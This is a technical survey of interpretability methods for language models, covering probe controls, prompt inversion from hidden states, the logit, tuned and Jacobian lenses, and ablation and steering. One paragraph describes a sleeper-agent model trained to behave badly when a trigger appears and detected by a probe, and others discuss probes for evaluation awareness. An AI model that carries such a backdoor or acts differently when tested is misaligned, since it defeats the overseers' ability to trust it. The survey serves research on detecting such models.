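*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a typical pipeline. It takes the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state at the last prompt token in each of 29 layers, rescales them, compresses them to 16 and fits a logistic regression. It does this five times, each time testing on a different fifth of the data.

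Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can be misleading when one category is much more common. If 90% of answers are correct, a probe that always predicts "correct" is 90% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two positive examples score 3 and 1, and two negative ones score 2 and 0, the positive example scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

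Barez and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave badly whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the difference of means to compute a direction from prompts in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" That direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

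Randomness in sampling limits how accurately any probe can predict a property of the sampled text. Merzouk and colleagues had the model answer each test problem ten times and used the median length of nine answers to predict the length of the tenth. The average error was 34.8 tokens, which is roughly the lowest error a predictor could achieve from the prompt alone.

| Predictor of answer length | Average error (tokens) |
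|---|---|
| Median length for every problem | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Length and words of the prompt | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The probe covers 69% of the distance from the constant guess to this approximate limit, but the prompt's length and words are enough to get half of that improvement.

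### Hidden states almost surely identify the prompt

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over a transformer's random initial weights, two different prompts give it different final hidden states at the last position.

For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last position when the model has weights θ, and consider the squared distance

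D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide when D(θ) is zero. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so D is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. We can rule out the first possibility by finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If they first differ at position 3, for example, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to position 3. Randomly chosen weights therefore produce a collision with probability zero. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, this holds for all pairs at once.

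Nikolaou and colleagues proved that training almost surely doesn't move the weights into the collision set, because a gradient descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also guarantees no minimum distance between hidden states, and hardware rounds numbers, so it is important to test actual models.

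Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions (distances below 0.000001). For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. They also found none after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the analysis to each layer and shows that the weights without collisions form an open set, so a model with no collisions at a layer will still have none after any sufficiently small change to its weights.

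Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position. For the prompt "The capital of France is", SIPIT starts with the state at the first position, which depends only on the first token, and tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps "The" and tries tokens at the second position, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V attempts, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took about 3,900 seconds.

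SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position. The theorem implies that the last position's vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. At each position, they used gradient descent to adjust a free vector in place of the token's embedding until the model's hidden state matched the target. They then tested the real tokens nearest to that vector. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

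The method recovered content words almost perfectly. Most of its errors were common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. It could also detect its own errors, because a wrong token produces a hidden state that clearly differs from the target. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used for comparison and was 27 to 47 times as fast, so the errors came from the search method, not from missing information.

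These results make it almost trivial that a hidden state contains a given piece of information about the prompt. If the hidden state identifies the prompt, a powerful enough probe could decode anything the prompt determines, such as its language, whether it has an odd number of letters, or the model's probability for any next token. This is true even of an untrained model, because the theorem covers random initial weights. Years before the proof, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding.

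A more useful question is how easily a probe can extract the property. This is the main reason to prefer linear probes, which can do little computation of their own. Barez and colleagues also describe Voita and Titov's (2020) description-length measure, which combines a probe's accuracy with its complexity. By this measure, a hidden state encodes a property more strongly if a simpler probe can extract it.

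### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For comparison, they introduced the control task that Wang and colleagues later used with Pythia. It gives each word type a random tag, so if "cat" gets the adverb tag, every "cat" is tagged as an adverb. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

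A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, its selectivity is 7 points. The 97% is weak evidence that the hidden states represent grammar, because the same kind of probe can score nearly as high by memorising arbitrary labels. It would be much stronger evidence if the control score were 60%. Even with a selectivity of 7 points, though, the hidden states may contain a lot of grammatical information, because the probe may have scored 97% on the real task without memorising labels.

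Hewitt and Liang used hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's accuracy was 0.1 points higher on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored better only because a probe can identify each word more easily from it.

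The control score is supposed to reflect the probe's capacity, but it also depends on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by running the control task on a model with random weights, where accuracy dropped substantially. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, because each word always has the same tag. In real text, a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The control therefore measures how well a probe can learn a list of words and their tags, which may be a poor guide to how well it could work out a property that depends on context.

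In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could have predicted success from a hidden state's position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC exceeded this control's by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

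Researchers also often shuffle labels across all examples, which is a weaker test. Shuffling leaves no rule to memorise, so a probe should score near chance on new examples no matter how powerful it is. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes stayed at the baseline while most of the real probes were almost perfect. A result like this rules out leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't show that the probe was too weak to compute the property itself.

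### Ruling out simpler explanations

A probe may succeed because the property is obvious from the wording of the prompt. The usual check is to train a classifier on the text alone, often using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.904, so detecting toxicity from hidden states is unremarkable. For sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and the method based on hidden states reached 0.97, because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on how the words combine. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe.

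A harder test uses prompts with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such prompts to test probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. The probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. Comparing probes with a text baseline can also help show when a model computes something. In *Why2Speak*, probes for a model's decision on whether to intervene did only slightly better than word counts before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. The later hidden states therefore reflected computation the model had done since reading the prompt.

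A text baseline can only rule out cues simple enough for it to detect. The hidden state is a function of the prompt, so a text classifier as powerful as the language model would match any probe's accuracy.

Training probes on an untrained network as well tests whether their accuracy depends on the network's training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT, an early transformer, with probes on 100 copies of BERT that have random weights. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In part-of-speech tagging, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

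BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Random layers preserve much of the information about which words are in the text, and a probe can use words such as "awful" directly. The control discounts any information that survives random processing. In another of the paper's experiments, the token embeddings of a small Pythia model alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones.

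Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise something else. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains control probes on random vectors instead of hidden states, to test whether the probe and dataset could produce the score by themselves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) keeps the hidden states but replaces the probe's direction with random ones. In six models, the random directions had an AUROC of about 0.5 for distinguishing test prompts from ordinary conversations. Their average is guaranteed to be 0.5, because reversing a direction that scores 0.8 gives one that scores 0.2. But the individual scores also stayed close to 0.5, so an arbitrary direction would not separate the two kinds of prompt. By contrast, MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of prompt for their sleeper agent were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

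Testing a probe on held-out topics shows whether it has learned something specific to its dataset. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to predict, at each token, how much of the answer remained, then tested them on other datasets. Probes trained on ordinary questions were more accurate than always guessing the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on requests to count up or down to a given number were more accurate in only 2 of 28 cases, both of which tested a probe trained on one counting task on the other. The number in a counting prompt fixes the answer's length, so the probe can use any direction in the hidden states that tracks that number. Even the more general probes were often inaccurate on unfamiliar data. One trained on long reasoning problems was off by 108 tokens on the grade-school problems, where guessing the median was off by 70.

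The model's own probabilities are another useful baseline, because a probe near the last layer may only be detecting what the model is about to output. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports the scores of its grammaticality probes alongside those of the models' log-probabilities for the same sentences. If a probe scored no better than the log-probabilities, there would be no reason to think it had found information that the output doesn't already contain.

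### Reconstructing hidden states from properties

Even with these controls, it can be hard to tell which of two correlated properties a hidden state represents. Suppose a hidden state is a single number h that equals property A, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and property B agrees with A in 90% of cases. A probe for B will be 90% accurate, although h represents only A.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a regression that takes a list of candidate properties and reconstructs the hidden state. They measure its error as unexplained variance,

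UV = (squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (total variation of the hidden states),

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the average hidden state. They then remove one property, fit the regression again, and see how much UV rises.

In the example, A and B together reconstruct h perfectly, so UV is 0. Removing B leaves UV at 0, but removing A raises it to 0.36, because B has a correlation of 0.8 with h and so explains only 0.8² = 64% of its variance. The encoding probe therefore attributes h to A. If A and B always had the same value, removing either one would leave UV at 0, and no analysis of those examples could separate them.

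Shen and colleagues applied the encoding probe to BERT and to wav2vec2, a transformer that processes recorded speech. Ordinary probes on wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores don't show which property shapes the hidden states more, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels. The encoding probe, which puts both properties on the same scale, gave the opposite order. Removing the speech sounds raised UV more than removing the speaker's identity did.

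The difference was clearest in a version of wav2vec2 that Shen and colleagues had trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, UV was close to 1 when the speaker's identity was left out, but barely rose when the speech sounds were left out. Ordinary probes could still decode the speech sounds from those layers more accurately than the baseline. Probes can therefore decode a property that accounts for almost none of the variation in the hidden states.

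They also examined whether probes for grammar only detect which words are present, since many words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category. In both BERT and the speech models, removing information about word meaning and form raised UV more than removing grammatical information did. But removing only the grammatical information also raised UV, so words alone don't explain the success of grammar probes.

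These comparisons depend on how the researchers represent each property as numbers, because a longer, more detailed list can explain more variance. The regression is linear, so it can miss nonlinear relationships. Explained variance also doesn't measure influence on the output. A direction in which hidden states hardly vary may still have a large effect on the next token, and testing this would require changing the hidden state, which neither kind of probe does.

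## Reading present and future words from the middle layers

A lens translates a middle-layer hidden state into a ranking of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. It can therefore reveal a word that nobody was looking for, while a probe can only find properties that a researcher thought to test for. The lens applies the model's unembedding, which the model itself uses only on the last layer. The three main lenses differ in how they compensate for the skipped layers.

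### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, simply skips those layers. It applies the model's final step to the hidden state at layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the lens shows what the model would output if the later layers added nothing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this assumes a concept at layer ℓ already has the direction it will have at the output. That is roughly true near the end of the network, but in early layers the readouts are unreliable and biased towards certain tokens. The lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

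Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens (2023) to correct for the mismatch between layers. It has a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses the same method. It starts with A_ℓ as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens initially equals the logit lens, and then adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output.

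Training a lens to match the model's output works well for finding out how early a prediction takes shape, but it can hide the steps that led there. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". If the middle layers encode "spider" and the model then outputs "8", a lens trained this way does best by translating "spider" into "8". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that the tuned lens, which is trained this way, tends to skip ahead like this and was less useful than the older logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

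### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third method, the Jacobian lens. Suppose we change one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t very slightly and let the rest of the computation run. The last layer's vectors at position t and at every later position t′ will shift slightly too. The Jacobian matrix, ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, lists how fast each number in the final vector changes with each number in the middle one. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text:

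J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t,

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens again. With the averaged Jacobian, the top tokens are words that the hidden state would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later. The Jacobian for one prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt, and averaging reduces the influence of any single use. For example, a hidden state that encodes France might raise the probability of "Paris" in a question about capitals and "French" in one about languages.

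The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but the two maps can differ when the hidden states aren't Gaussian. Suppose the later layers turn a single number h into h³, which has slope 3h². If h follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is always +1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average Jacobian matches the best linear fit for any well-behaved function as long as the hidden states are Gaussian. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that real hidden states are far from Gaussian because a few of their entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

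Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work, gives a more intuitive explanation in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). A regression learns everything that tends to accompany a concept by the last layer, including what the later layers derive from it. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change to the hidden state that is too small to trigger this further processing, so it stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

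Because the lens uses an average, it can miss a direction that matters in every context if the direction's effect keeps changing sign. Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens's response to a direction is the product of three quantities: how strongly the direction affects the last layer, how steady the effect is across later positions, and how steady it is across contexts. The earlier example with two units, where the answer was y = ab, is an extreme case. The derivative of y with respect to a is b, which averages zero, so an average Jacobian would give no weight to a, even though flipping a always reverses the answer.

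The lens also can't detect content that doesn't influence the output, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out. So an empty readout is weak evidence that a hidden state lacks a concept.

### What the readouts contain at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, the readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they often contain words that relate to the task but appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. The same word also tends to rank near the top at neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next token.

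In one example, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" over a range of middle layers, then "edly", the rest of the word being copied, in the final layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

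These words could be by-products of the computation, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing them changed the answer. In the question about the animal that spins webs, they swapped the hidden state's components along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant". The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

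Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", worked earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude, but in some prompts that his team tried on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective.

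The noise in the first third of the network could mean either that the early layers contain little the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read them. Yan and colleagues offer evidence for the second explanation in Qwen3-8B, where the linear approximation's errors were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence for the first from an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers the hidden state varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture, but from about layer 38 it was close to one country or the other. Something in the model changes at that depth, but the earlier layers may still have readable content.

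### The J-space and its share of the hidden state

The Jacobian lens gives every token a direction at each layer, its row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of these directions could reproduce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that a few of the directions can produce with no negative weights. They usually allow at most 25 directions, which is the median number that improve the reconstruction of a middle-layer hidden state by more than random directions would.

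These directions explain at most 10% of the hidden state's variance at any layer, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

The J-space has a small share of the variance but a much larger share of the influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They computed a vector for each possible answer from prompts such as "Tell me about rugby" and split it into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately between two answers, scaling all changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

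A small part of a hidden state's variance can have most of the effect on the output. Suppose a hidden state has two independent numbers, one with a variance of 100 that later layers don't use and one with a variance of 1 that determines the answer. The second number accounts for only about 1% of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that a direction the lens emphasises may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

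### What the model can do without it

To suppress the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the hidden state's components along the ten most active lens directions at each position, over a band of layers. They left alone any token that was among the ten likeliest next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply be blocking the answer. The effects on Sonnet 4.5 varied widely between tasks:

| Almost unaffected, even by the strongest suppression | Fell well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5 |
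|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Open trivia questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating and writing sonnets |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Two-step factual questions and Caesar ciphers |

Accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to near zero under the strongest suppression. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, perhaps because the written steps replaced the missing intermediate concepts.

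Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The table only partly supports this, because the model could still recognise a correct fact among several options but did much worse at producing one.

Other experiments show that hidden states can influence the output without going through the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so something in its hidden states must have tracked the line's length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages. A lens readout can therefore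 help explain a model's answer to a question about a text while missing the information that shapes its ordinary writing.

### Limits, replication and newer lenses

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers don't know how often this happens. They drew the boundary between the middle and final layers after looking at the data, and they have no rule for predicting which tasks need the J-space.

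Nanda's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 short prompts to compute the average. Nanda considers the lens a clear improvement on the logit lens and good for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but less good for confirming them. He expects it to miss concepts and produce false positives. He also doubts some of the experiments in which the model writes a long text after an intervention. Removing the directions for words such as "fake" may mainly stop the model from writing those words, which then changes the rest of the text.

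How much the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens depends on the measure. Nanda notes that versions restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in the original tests, so most of the measured gain came from including later positions. In the Italian model Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found only two to four more suppressed words with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens at each depth, and the largest difference was 25 against 21. Results also depend on which words researchers look for. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a readout based on Anthropic's word list had a median AUROC of 0.531, close to chance, while a longer list reached 0.717. A commenter on Nanda's review used a public lens to detect when a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 against 0.690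 for word counts, a smaller margin than the commenter had required in advance.

Several groups have modified the lens. Yan and colleagues found that a small minority of position pairs dominates the average, mostly pairs of neighbouring positions and a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. An intermediate concept appeared in the top ten at an average of 18.7 places per prompt with all pairs, 22.1 with only the strongest 20%, and 16.5 with only the strongest 1%. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to longer concepts by treating a first token in the readout as a clue and having the model complete the rest.

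In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) run the hidden state through the model's real remaining layers instead of using a linear approximation. They block attention to every other position so that new information can't enter from the rest of the prompt. The method requires no fitting, and it beat the logit and Jacobian lenses at recovering known concepts in most of the models they tested. However, real layers can compute as well as translate, so they might derive "8" from "spider", much as a powerful probe might. The method reduces this risk by weakening the updates in the last fifth of the network, where models turn towards predicting the next token.

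### Why a hidden state can bear on later words

When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves facts about Jordan, including "basketball", at the token "Jordan". Nanda uses this example to explain why the Jacobian lens benefits from including later positions. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan", but attention at "of" can retrieve it three or four tokens later.

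Training rewards this. Write loss_t for the loss on the token that follows position t. Since later positions attend to earlier ones, the gradient for a hidden state has two parts:

∂(total loss)/∂h_ℓ,t = ∂loss_t/∂h_ℓ,t + the sum of ∂loss_t′/∂h_ℓ,t over all later t′.

The first part pushes the hidden state towards predicting the next token, and the second towards being useful to later positions. For the last layer, the second part is zero, because no attention head reads that layer's output. Any information that later positions use must therefore be in an earlier layer, which fits the finding that the final layers' readouts shift towards the next token.

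A hidden state can contain information about later words even if the model didn't compute it for that purpose. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a hidden state that encodes New York City helps to predict the next word, "New", and as a side effect also helps to predict "York". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this kind of information "breadcrumbs". They use "pre-caching" for the case where a model computes something at one position because later positions will need it. Training a copy of the model without the gradient that flows back from later positions can separate the two, because whatever the copy still learns to compute must be useful at its own position.

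Changing the hidden state can also provide evidence that a model prepares a later word, if the change affects both that word and the words leading up to it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night" to complete as a rhyming couplet. At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When they swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", it ended with "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. This single example doesn't establish how often models plan.

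### How far ahead hidden states predict the output

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, made an early attempt to measure this in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took a single hidden state from one text and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. If the model then continued as it had in the original text, the hidden state must have contained information about that continuation. In the best version, they trained a prompt of ten vectors to draw out as much of this information as possible. They compared it with a fixed prompt in ordinary words and with a linear model that predicts later last-layer vectors from the hidden state:

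| Token predicted | Trained prompt | Fixed prompt | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| One further on | 48.4% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Two further on | 43.7% | 30.0% | 19.0% |
| Three further on | 46.9% | 36.5% | 15.8% |

The two prompt methods received other tokens as well as the hidden state, so the 48.4% that people often cite as the share of later tokens one hidden state can predict depended partly on that extra information. To test for "York", Pal and colleagues supplied the "New" that came before it, and to test for tokens further on, they supplied all the tokens in between. This probably explains why the prompt methods' accuracy didn't fall steadily with distance, as it did for the linear model, which received only the hidden state. The trained prompt still did more than twice as well as a baseline that predicts each token from the one before, so the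 hidden state contributed a good deal. All the test cases came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which may have made them easier than average.

Answers and story events come much later than the next few tokens. Zur and colleagues, who predicted a model's distribution over answers from its hidden states, also tried steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states as the model writes. In the problem about the price of a book, their vector was the difference between the mean hidden state from 500 responses that ended in the target answer and the mean from 500 that didn't. From each token of the original response, they had the model finish the response ten times with the vector added.

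Steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly often before the token "loss", where the likely answer changed, and almost never after it. Across token positions, the success of steering had a correlation of 0.57, on logarithmic scales, with the probability that the model would reach that answer without steering. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer while they are still uncertain. However, the correlation is with the probability of one answer, not with uncertainty, so it may partly mean that a model is easier to steer towards an answer it was already likely to give. The steering analysis also covered only four problems.

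Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four open models write 500 stories each, and used another language model to mark 23,355 main events. Each event could involve a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, or a combination of these. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of each event to predict which kinds of change the following events would involve.

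In all four models, the probes beat a constant guess for at least the next four events. Much of that success may come from the story so far, since an unresolved quarrel makes a later change in a relationship more likely whether or not the hidden states encode a plan for one. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the story up to that point. The hidden-state probes did significantly better than the embedding probes only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a probe ranks events with a property above those without it. A stronger text-based predictor might reduce that lead. For later events, there is no evidence yet that hidden states predict better than the text does.

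Jung and colleagues then used the probe's direction for changes between characters to steer two of the models. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction at the second-highest strength raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. The highest strength produced larger shifts, but some stories became repetitive or had no events. In Gemma-4-31B, whose hidden states had given the most accurate predictions of the four, steering in either direction reduced the share at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated.

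## Changing hidden states to see whether the output changes

Probes and lenses don't change the model's computation, so they can show that part of a hidden state is correlated with the output, but not that the output depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers change that part while the model is running and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. They can remove the part (ablation), replace it with the same part from another run (patching) or add a chosen vector to it (steering).

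### How each intervention works

Researchers first run the model on a prompt and record its hidden states and output. They then run it again on the same prompt, but change the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position and let the later layers continue from the changed state.

To ablate a direction u of length one, the software subtracts the hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

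The component along u is now zero on every prompt, and everything perpendicular to u is unchanged. Researchers can also set a single unit's value to zero, but the output may change only because zero is unusual for that unit. For example, if a unit stays between 8 and 10 on ordinary text, the later layers have never received a zero from it. Setting the unit to its average of 9 instead removes its variation between prompts and keeps its value in the usual range.

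Patching uses two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The software copies the vector at "Italy" from the second run into the position of "France" in the first. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied vector was enough to change which country the model answers about. How informative this is depends on the layer and on how much of the vector the software copies. Copying the whole vector before the first layer is equivalent to replacing "France" with "Italy" in the prompt, so it is bound to work, whereas copying a few directions in a middle layer tests a much more specific claim.

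In steering, the software adds a multiple of a vector v, which is often a difference of means like those used for probes:

h′ = h + αv.

A large α can push the hidden state further than any ordinary prompt would. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about the neurons of Qwen3-8B, provides an extreme example. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector inside a feed-forward stage, and it adds its value times a fixed vector to the residual stream. For each of the model's 442,368 neurons, the site's experiment added the neuron's fixed vector to the hidden states, then subtracted it instead, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. At the strongest setting, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as a typical hidden state, so the replies show what the vector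 can make the model say but are weak evidence about what the neuron does at its normal strength.

### Measuring the change

Suppose a model has to answer "True" or "False". The logit difference, or margin, is

M = z_True − z_False,

which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If no other token has a noticeable probability, a margin of 4 gives "True" a probability of 98%. Now suppose an ablation lowers the margin to 1, which gives 73%. The logit difference has changed by 3, and the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.24 nats. But the model's likeliest answer is still "True", so this prompt doesn't count towards the share of answers flipped.

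The flip rate is the easiest of the three measures to understand, but it depends on how large the margins were before the change. Lowering every margin by 3 flips the answers whose margins were between 0 and 3 and none of the others. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it also detects a shift from "True" to a word other than "False", but it doesn't show whether the right answer became more or less likely.

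### Controls for general damage

Moving a hidden state far enough in almost any direction will change the output. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random moves of the same size. For example, *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) moved hidden states late in four networks to a position typical of the right answer. This corrected 83–97% of wrong answers, compared with 2–4% for random moves.

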